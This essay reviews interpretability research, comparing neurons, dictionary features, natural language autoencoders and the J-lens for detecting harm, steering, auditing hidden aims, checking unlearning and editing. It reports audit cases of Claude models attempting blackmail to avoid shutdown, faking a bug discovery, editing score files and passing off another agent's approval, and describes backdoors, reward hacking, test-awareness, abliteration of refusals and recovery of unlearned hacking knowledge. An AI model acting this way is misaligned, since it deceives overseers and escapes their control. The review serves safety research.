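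Feldhus and Kopf consider tests of a unit's effects the most rigorous, because they can show that a description is more than a correlation. Such tests are still rare. In the survey, ten studies score labels by simulation and only three by intervening on the unit. But an intervention can't show whether a label correctly describes what triggers a unit, and a very strong one may not show what the unit normally causes, as with Qwen3-8B's "smallpox virus" neuron. Researchers should keep the unit within its usual range of activation and check whether the predicted words become more likely.

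An atlas should therefore give each unit two labels, one for its triggers and one for its effects, with a separate score for each.

### Comparing units of different kinds

A label score of 0.9 means little until we know what an arbitrary unit would score. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a dictionary in which some parts stayed at or near their random starting values. The first version fixed the directions the dictionary writes, the second fixed the directions it reads, and the third let the written directions move during training but kept each at a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point. These dictionaries scored 0.87 for label quality, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. They also did about as well as ordinary ones when researchers used their features to change particular facts about people and places.

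The third version is less random than it sounds. A vector can have a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and 0.6 with some other direction, so training could move it a long way towards a real concept. The other versions also had trained parts. The experiment shows that good label scores are weak evidence that ordinary dictionary directions are the right ones, but because of this training, it doesn't show that those directions are arbitrary.

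Another control replaces the language model with an untrained one. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that dictionaries for models with random weights can have label scores similar to those for trained models. Even an untrained model produces different activations for different words, so a unit could respond only to "Tom" and be correctly labelled "Tom".

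Tests of whole dictionaries need checking too, since atlas makers use them to decide which dictionary to publish. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six tests in SAEBench, the standard collection, and concluded that researchers should stop using two of them:

- Targeted probe perturbation removes the features most closely tied to one class, such as a profession, and checks whether this harms a probe for that class more than probes for other classes. When the test removed 50 or more features, dictionaries scored worse the longer they had trained.
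- Spurious correlation removal starts with a probe that has learned to confuse two concepts, such as being a doctor and being male. It then removes the features tied to one of them and measures how much of the confusion disappears. On artificial data with known features, a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of 35 trained ones.

SAEBench's label score was fairly stable. When Chanin repeated it on one dictionary with different random seeds, only gaps of about 0.016 or more between scores were reliable. The gap between 0.87 and 0.90 is therefore probably real, though small. But the audit's artificial features have no meaning in ordinary language, so they could not be used to check whether better dictionaries get better label scores.

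The intruder test is the fairest way to compare neurons, directions and pieces of the weights, because it needs only a number for how active each unit is on each text. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), an evaluator saw four texts that activated a unit and one that activated only other units, and had to pick out this intruder. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The paper also compared results at different strengths of activation, which shows whether the texts that activate a unit weakly have anything in common.

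To compare kinds of unit fairly, researchers should use the same model, texts and evaluator, and set each unit's threshold so that it counts as active on the same share of texts. Otherwise a narrow dictionary feature could score higher than a neuron just because it is active on fewer texts. Each kind also needs a random control from the same part of the model. Neurons could be compared with random mixtures of neurons from the same layer, and residual-stream directions with random directions in the stream. The evidence that a kind of unit is special is stronger for the kind that beats its control by the larger margin. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes earlier work in which dictionary features were more interpretable than neurons, principal components and random directions.

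The intruder test measures whether the texts have something in common, but not whether the model uses it. Researchers could test whether the model uses it by changing the activations by the same amount along each unit's direction and along random directions. An evaluator would see which words became more likely and choose the matching label from five. Neither test suits a circuit, because a circuit has no single level of activity. Researchers can instead compare the effect of removing the circuit with the effect of removing random groups of the same size, as Shilov and colleagues did for groups of neurons.

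### Descriptions without a list

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has no list of units to label. It writes a new description for every activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, make one from two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and describes it in a few short passages. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training reduces the squared error

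‖h − R(z)‖²

where h is the activation, z is the description and R(z) is the reconstruction. Before this, both copies practise on summaries that Claude has written of the text leading up to each activation. Without that practice, some early versions wrote garbled text even as their reconstructions improved. The finished NLAs for three Claude models explained 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

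A description can be false even when the activation can be reconstructed well from it. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that researchers use reconstruction because they don't know what an activation encodes and so can't check a description directly. If the verbalizer always wrote "cat" for dogs and "dog" for cats, and the reconstructor swapped them back, the reconstruction would be just as good, but the descriptions would mislead every reader. Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that no reconstruction score can rule out this kind of private code. Such codes don't seem to be the main problem in practice, since the Claude NLAs' reconstructions became only slightly worse when researchers paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French.

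A description can also help identify an activation while being wrong about the details. In one case, an NLA claimed that a text about Korean historical records mentioned a particular chronicle, which it did not. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. The preceding text contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of the NLAs' claims. Yet a language model that saw only the descriptions could pick the true continuation of the text from ten options 97–99% of the time. Some of the unsupported claims could still be true of the model that produced the activations, since it may represent things that the text doesn't state.

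Denamganaï tested whether readers could use the descriptions to tell true accounts of a conversation from false ones. A score of 0% meant doing no better than with a mismatched description, and 100% meant a perfect ranking. For Qwen2.5-7B, readers scored 58–74% when they only had to recognise which conversation a description came from. When the false accounts changed one or two details, a language model scored 12% reading the descriptions and at least 92% reading the conversation itself.

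Interventions provide better evidence. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse, ran both descriptions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to Claude's activation. About half the time, Claude then ended the line with a rhyme that fitted the new description. In another experiment, a prompt offered a reward for even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made Claude more likely to give an odd number. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that this links the activation to Claude's choice, but argue that it doesn't show the activation is a belief about rewards, because it could equally represent the instructions or a tendency towards certain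 answers.

NLAs can also reveal information that a model does not report when asked. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to judge an essay writer's native language, a blogger's age group and the period of a book. It was usually more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the texts. Rewarding true claims and penalising false ones briefly at the end of training made the descriptions more accurate, but doing so throughout made them vague. Longer training improved the reconstructions but made the descriptions less likely to reveal a book's period or the method behind the answer to a maths problem.

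Because an NLA has no fixed units, researchers can't score a label once and reuse it. They have to check each important claim separately, and an atlas can help. In one test, a faulty tool returned 492 as the answer to a sum, but Claude reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Claude had computed the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this, because a dictionary feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while Claude was processing the question.

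## Which level of description serves which job

The standard an atlas entry must meet depends on what the reader wants to do with it. A company that filters harmful requests needs units that together respond to almost all such requests and to little else, whether or not those units affect the model. An engineer who wants to change the model's behaviour needs a unit with a causal effect, and usually its location in the weights too. An auditor looking for a hidden aim needs the atlas to cover behaviours that nobody has thought of yet.

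In the second of their November 2026 posts, Shone and Dunlap tried neurons on several of these jobs. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons from open models, using the texts that activated each neuron most, its automatic description and its J-lens readings. A neuron atlas can contain all of this information, so the study also tests whether such an atlas would help someone who has no labelled examples.

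### Detecting harmful text

A neuron can be used as a detector by flagging every text on which its activation passes a threshold. In Shone and Dunlap's tests, such detectors generally found harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did. Keyword search is a weak baseline, because it misses requests that avoid the keyword and flags news stories that contain it. The detectors usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so they are most useful to a team that faces a new kind of harm and has not yet collected examples of it.

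Learned dictionaries have also done worse than trained detectors. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. They were most interested in prompts unlike the training examples, because attackers keep finding new wordings. An ordinary linear probe on the residual stream was almost perfect even on these. A single dictionary feature could not separate harmful from harmless prompts even in the training examples. A probe that combined about 20 features could, and it also worked on new prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar ones.

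This was partly because the dictionary lost information. An ordinary probe trained on its reconstructions also did worse on unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the original activations. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The dictionary was useful for checking the data, because a probe built from a few labelled features is easy to read and quickly exposed accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. Even so, the team gave SAE research a lower priority afterwards.

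*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) had a similar result when it compared methods on hundreds of concepts in two Gemma 2 models. Difference-of-means vectors were among the best detectors, and SAE features were not competitive. The test matched SAE features to concepts by their labels, so some features may have failed because their labels were wrong. But a reader of the atlas would rely on the same labels and could be misled in the same way.

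### Steering

For steering, an atlas has to supply a vector that has a reliable effect at a strength that leaves the rest of the model's behaviour intact. AxBench gave each reply three scores from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently, then took their harmonic mean. A reply that scored 0 on any of the three therefore got 0 overall, which penalises steering so strong that the text becomes nonsense. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored highest, followed by finetuning, and SAE features again did poorly.

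Later work suggests that people had been steering with the wrong features. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025), Arad, Mueller and Belinkov discarded features that had little effect on the words they were expected to promote. This made steering two to three times as effective, and competitive with trained methods. Anthropic's Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) looked for the explanation in the weights and found that *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*. An atlas's compilers could compute both measures once for every feature and include them in its entry.

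Shone and Dunlap found that the output vectors of their chosen neurons steered behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Neurons did better here than in detection, which makes sense because a neuron's output vector is by definition something the model writes. However, AxBench found that a good prompt steers better than trained vectors, so this result does not show that neurons are the best way to control a model. Steering tests on neurons also need arbitrary neurons as a control. In *Neuron Persona Library*, about 4% of strong pushes on arbitrary neurons changed who Qwen3-8B claimed to be, so a neuron picked for its persona label has to succeed much more often than that.

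A direction that detects a behaviour well can be useless for changing it. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to switch off backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains some trigger, in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They built a direction from six questions that Anthropic researchers had used to construct a successful probe for backdoored models. Steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions, and no single steering intervention disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who suspects a backdoor does not know the trigger. They also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers.

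### Auditing a model for hidden aims

Shone and Dunlap's auditing experiment is the clearest evidence so far that neurons can help an auditor find a behaviour it wasn't told to look for. 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the study. The researchers assembled 68 adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour. Fifty-eight produced a hidden behaviour, such as stating an implanted falsehood, exploiting a flaw in a scoring rule or assuming the user's gender. The other ten were clean. Claude Opus 5.5 audited the models without any information about how each was trained.

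The auditor investigated every one of the 58 models three times with each of three sets of tools, which makes 174 audits per set:

| Tools | Correct audits |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, plus steering along the directions that finetuning changed most | 61% |
| Both of these, plus neuron readings | 75% |

Giving the auditor the full set of tools rather than outputs alone improved the results on 31 of the 68 models and worsened them on one. The neuron readings were especially useful for an adapter that made a model bring up Israeli food only when the year was 2027. None of the audit prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs, but the auditor with neuron readings identified it all three times.

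The readings probably worked because finetuning reuses neurons that acquired their functions in pretraining. If so, the original model's neuron labels still apply to the finetuned model, and the auditor can look for neurons that have become more or less active. This comparison requires access to the original model, which an outside auditor may lack. These adapters were also small changes, and the comparison may fail if long training gives neurons new functions.

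The 75% covers only models with something to find. Measuring false accusations requires clean models, and ten are too few to estimate the rate precisely. Even if the auditor had cleared all ten, its true rate of false accusations could be as high as about one in four, since an auditor with a 26% rate would still clear all ten about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Claude Opus 5.5 also graded the audits, using a description of each adapter's training that nobody would have in a real investigation. The experiment did not compare neurons with dictionary features, so it doesn't show whether a good dictionary would have helped as much.

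Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described the best-known test of dictionaries, an auditing game, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One invented flaw was that reward models score recipes higher when they contain chocolate, so the model added chocolate where it did not belong. Three teams had access to the weights and training data and discovered the hidden aim, while a fourth could only converse with the model and did not. The successful teams' methods included SAE features, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The game shows that a dictionary can be part of a successful audit, but not that the audit would have failed without it.

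Methods that describe activations in words have since reduced the dependence on training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. Agents with a natural language autoencoder did better than agents without one, and could succeed even with no access to the data that had made the model misaligned.

### What the J-lens showed in audits of Claude

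Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to several cases from Anthropic's alignment audits. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays an assistant that reads a company's email and learns that an executive who is having an affair plans to shut the assistant down that day. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed "leverage", "scandal" and the start of "blackmail" as the model read about the affair, and "threat", "survival" and "preservation" as it read about the shutdown.

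The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. To find out whether this recognition affected the model's conduct, the researchers collected 27 or so tokens of this kind, including "scenario", "simulation" and "mock", and removed their J-lens vectors from the middle layers. They ran each of six versions of the prompt 30 times:

| | Normal model | After the removal |
|---|---|---|
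| States in its reasoning that the situation is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

A safety team that ran only the ordinary test would have reported no blackmail. Without those vectors, the model still declined in 93% of runs, usually because it judged blackmail to be wrong. So recognising the test was only a minor reason for the model's good behaviour.

In other audits, the lens showed early or unspoken signs of dishonesty. After failing to find a bug in some code, Claude Opus 4.6 decided to plant one and report it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model changed course and "fake" at the word "add", before anything in the model's text suggested deception. When Opus 4.6 edited a file of performance scores instead of improving the performance, the lens showed "manipulation" and "realistic". When it had a second agent approve its action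 and treated that as a person's approval, the lens showed "fake" and "fraud".

These readings help an investigator who already has a suspicious transcript. They are harder to use as an alarm, because the same word can have opposite meanings. When an auditor gave Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team, the lens showed "fake", "fraud" and "injection", but the model was the target of the deception. In the blackmail test, "fake" meant that the model doubted the scenario, and in the code audit it meant that the model was about to invent a bug. A monitor that counted occurrences of "fake" would treat all three cases the same. It would also need testing on many honest transcripts to measure how often it raises false alarms.

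The lens can also miss the aims an auditor would most like to find, which are those that training has made automatic. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that all strategic thinking passes through the J-space, and they expect that a well-practised misaligned behaviour could bypass it, as writing Spanish does. A clean J-lens reading is therefore much weaker evidence than a suspicious one.

### Checking whether unlearning removed knowledge

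Developers sometimes train a model to forget dangerous material, such as how to attack computer systems. An atlas used to check the result has to distinguish erased knowledge from knowledge the model retains but no longer expresses. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had undergone this unlearning. The usual test, WMDP-cyber, has 1,987 four-option questions on cybersecurity. Some of the models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing.

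The researchers then removed the letters A to D and compared the model's probabilities for the text of each answer. According to 凤凰网, 14 of 23 unlearned models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. A model can score low on the lettered version just because it has lost the ability to choose a letter. But the new measure may overstate what a model knows, since a model with no knowledge of hacking may still give the correct answer a higher probability if its wording is more natural. Comparing the unlearned models with one that had never seen the material would show how much this affects the results.

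Interventions support the same conclusion. In several of the unlearned models, which have about 460,000 neurons each, restoring a few dozen neurons to their earlier state made some of the suppressed answers rank first again. It seems unlikely that so few neurons contained the deleted knowledge, since erasing a single fact usually requires changing more. In Shone and Dunlap's first study, 15 of 18 facts each required changes to between 44 and 273 neurons.

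Examining the neurons also showed how different methods hide knowledge. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to predict the unwanted text badly, and three related methods let the model work out the answer and then suppress it near the output. They suppress it by raising the activations of neurons that are active on all kinds of text, typically by a factor of 3 to 50. The methods that looked most successful on the exam worked more like a backdoor triggered by text about cybersecurity. When the model reads such text, something disrupts its computation. If that is right, wording that avoids the trigger might recover the knowledge, and an exam of ordinary questions would not show that it was recoverable.

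For two of these methods, K-FADE and CUT, the disruption was largely a shift along one direction. Removing that direction raised the share of questions where the correct answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%, so the diagnosis did not depend on neurons alone. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) obtained a similar result using only directions. It measured how unlearning changed a model's activations at each layer, then subtracted that change from the unlearned model's activations. Much of the knowledge came back, more in Gemma than in Qwen. The paper tuned the strength of the subtraction to recover as much as possible, which is appropriate for estimating what a determined attacker could extract.

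*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) conjectures that existing unlearning methods in general suppress the sensitive outputs but leave the knowledge in the hidden activations. Shone and Dunlap's results support this for most of the models they tested but leave nine of the 23 undecided. Those nine may have lost the knowledge or hold it in a form that ranking the answers doesn't detect. Retraining offers another check. Deeb and Roger showed in 2024 that finetuning unlearned models on some of the deleted facts brought accuracy on other, unrelated deleted facts back to 88% of its original level. An atlas can show where to look for remaining knowledge, but a developer who wants to certify that the knowledge is gone should also run the retraining test.

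### Editing a behaviour

Engineers who want to change a model permanently need to know which weights to alter and what else depends on them. VPD's subcomponents are specific parts of the weights, which was enough for the emoticon edit in a small model, but no one has made a similar edit in a large one.

Neurons also have a definite location, but usually no single neuron is responsible for a behaviour. When Shone and Dunlap intervened on the neurons that recall the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Borges instead of García Márquez, according to 凤凰网, an answer that fits the remaining clues about a famous Latin American writer. Deleting a dangerous fact this way may therefore make the model give a wrong answer confidently. Facts can also share neurons, so removing the "John" neuron to make a model forget John the Ripper would also make it slightly worse at naming the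 author of the fourth Gospel.

A known location is not always necessary, because one can remove a direction from every weight matrix at once. Let r be a vector of length 1 in the residual stream, and let W be any matrix that writes to the stream. Replacing W with

W′ = W − r(rᵀW)

ensures that its output never has a component along r, since rᵀW′ = rᵀW − rᵀW = 0. If one does this for all such matrices, nothing in the model can write along r any more. People have used this technique to strip models of the direction behind refusals, so that they comply with almost any request. Harabor and colleagues counted more than 9,000 models on the Hugging Face platform with "abliterated", the usual term for this, in their names.

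Abliteration is the most widely used edit based on interpretability, and it needed only one vector calculated from examples, not an atlas. It works because so much of refusal depends on one direction. It won't work for every behaviour, since steering along a single direction did not work on the backdoors in *Ghost Hunt*. An atlas could help engineers predict which behaviours it suits by recording how much of each behaviour disappears when its direction is removed, and which other behaviours change.

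### Explaining one output

Explaining a single answer requires the units that were active on that prompt and the connections between them, including those that pass through attention. Good coverage of other prompts is unnecessary. Lists of neurons are weakest at explaining attention, as the question about Dallas showed, and VPD has so far explained it only in a small model.

Dictionary features have filled this gap in at least one case that matters for safety. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of November 2025, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues studied 129 two-option multiple-choice questions, all of which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly. Accuracy fell to 48.1% when a sentence before the question said that the user wanted to do harm with the answer. They wanted to know whether the model was choosing the wrong answer strategically, in several steps of reasoning.

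The mechanism in the attention heads was simpler. Features for refusal on the query side (computed from the current position) interacted with features for harm on the key side (computed from the position being attended to) and lowered the score of the correct answer. As an invented example, suppose a head gives the correct option a score of 2 and the wrong one a score of 0, so that the correct option receives 88% of the attention the two share. If the interaction subtracts 2 from the correct option's score, each receives 50%, which would fit an accuracy close to guessing.

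One refusal feature accounted for most of the effect, and steering against it restored accuracy to 93%. This explanation is more convincing than a list of active concepts because it identifies the link that fails and predicts the effect of repairing it. However, it covers many similar prompts at once, and its two-option questions are much simpler than the incidents that companies now have to explain. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's investigations of cyberattacks by its models often depend on what a model was thinking when it acted. For a transcript of thousands of steps, reading the J-lens or an NLA at the critical moments is more practical than tracing every connection, although it shows less of the mechanism.

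### Comparing models and training stages

Neurons keep the same layer and index after finetuning, which the auditing and unlearning experiments required. A team can therefore list the neurons whose activity changed most and look up their labels without training anything.

Dictionaries can do this job too if the same dictionary fits both models. At OpenAI, Wang and colleagues (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) used one to study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly in general. They compared the features before and after this training and found a "toxic persona" feature. Its activity predicted whether a model was misaligned, and steering with it could produce or reduce the misalignment. Nobody had labelled examples of this persona beforehand, so a probe for it could only have been trained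 after the discovery.

Researchers can use the J-lens to compare stages of training by the words each stage adds. Gurnee and colleagues examined four versions of a model that other Anthropic researchers had trained to cheat on coding tasks. The first was a clean baseline, and the second had been finetuned on invented documents about cheating. The third had also learned to cheat through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs. The fourth had then received safety training. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, Gurnee and colleagues counted how often words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" ranked among the top ten at the start of the reply.

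The baseline produced almost none of these words. They appeared in the second version, became more frequent in the third and less frequent in the fourth, roughly in line with the misbehaviour. Even a request for a function to check credit card numbers, which offered no opportunity to cheat, produced "fraud" and "deliberately". But the second version had only been trained on text about cheating and had never received a reward for it, so the count may partly measure what text a model was trained on. On prompts unrelated to code, the lens showed no sign of the problem in any version, so an audit that used only ordinary conversation would have missed it.

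Models from different families share no neurons or directions. A transferred dictionary or a test for the same functional role can provide a first draft, as with the search for "chess" in Llama, but no one has tested either method by using it to find an unknown difference in behaviour between two families.

### Known risks and new hypotheses

A researcher may be content if one surprising entry in a hundred leads to a discovery, because the only loss is the time spent checking the other 99. But a safety team that runs a monitor on millions of conversations needs a lower rate of false alarms, and it also needs to know what share of the dangerous cases the monitor catches.

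For a known risk with plenty of examples, a probe is usually the better tool. Google DeepMind's results on harmful prompts are one example. Another is reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a good score. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a clear internal signal that accompanies this behavior, and probes trained on the signal can detect the cheating in real time and at scale. A company that needs such a monitor doesn't need to build a dictionary of a million features first.

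Simple probes can replace an atlas for monitoring, but not for discovering concepts, because a probe can detect only what its makers have labelled. No one would have collected examples of a model that recommends Israeli food in 2027, and a probe for an Othello disc's colour would have missed what the model actually represents. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction. A team can also use both tools, taking a candidate concept from an atlas and then collecting examples to train a probe for it.

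Careful testing of model behaviour is a more serious alternative to the atlas. Potts (2025), a Stanford linguist who helped create AxBench, argued in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that interpretability had no clear safety successes. His example was the version of GPT-4o that flattered its users excessively. As far as the public knows, people noticed the problem in the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions, without using any circuits or features. Potts wrote that if his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, he would rely first on large, diverse teams trying to make it misbehave, but would also invest in interpretability for when such tests begin to fail.

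The 2026 experiments weaken the first part of this argument. In Shone and Dunlap's audit, tools for inspecting the model's internals nearly doubled the success rate of an auditor that could otherwise only read outputs. The blackmail test showed that a model can behave well partly because it detects that it is being tested. But both experiments used artificial situations, and the auditor without internal tools still succeeded 40% of the time.

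There are also signs that the time Potts had in mind is getting closer. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term plan of decomposing models completely and now prioritizes work that could help safety teams within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, turning from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it can measure its progress directly (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

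Both changes raise the standard an atlas has to meet, though neither shows that an atlas is useless. A complete list of concepts that doesn't help with any particular job will have trouble finding a sponsor. Barez and colleagues' survey lists the pragmatic and ambitious approaches as two of six research orientations with different trade-offs. The harm-pressure study is a reason to continue some of the ambitious work, because the study's explanation depended on dictionary features that researchers had already built for general use.

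The table below grades each kind of unit on each job, with vectors trained or calculated from examples for comparison. "Good" means the unit did the job about as well as the best alternatives in a direct test, or clearly improved the result. "Partial" means it did worse than a simpler method, or the evidence consists of a few favourable cases. "Missing" means there is little or no evidence.

| Job | Neurons | Dictionary features | Planes and curves | Circuits and weight pieces | Roles read with the J-lens | Probes and vectors from examples |
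|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting harmful text | Partial | Partial | Missing | Missing | Missing | Good |
| Steering | Good | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Good |
| Auditing for hidden aims | Good | Partial | Missing | Missing | Partial | Partial |
| Checking unlearning | Good | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Good |
| Editing a behaviour permanently | Partial | Missing | Missing | Partial | Missing | Good for refusal |
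| Explaining one output | Partial | Good | Partial | Good in small models | Partial | Missing |
| Comparing a model with its finetuned versions | Good | Good | Missing | Missing | Partial | Partial |
| Comparing different model families | Missing | Partial | Missing | Missing | Partial | Missing |
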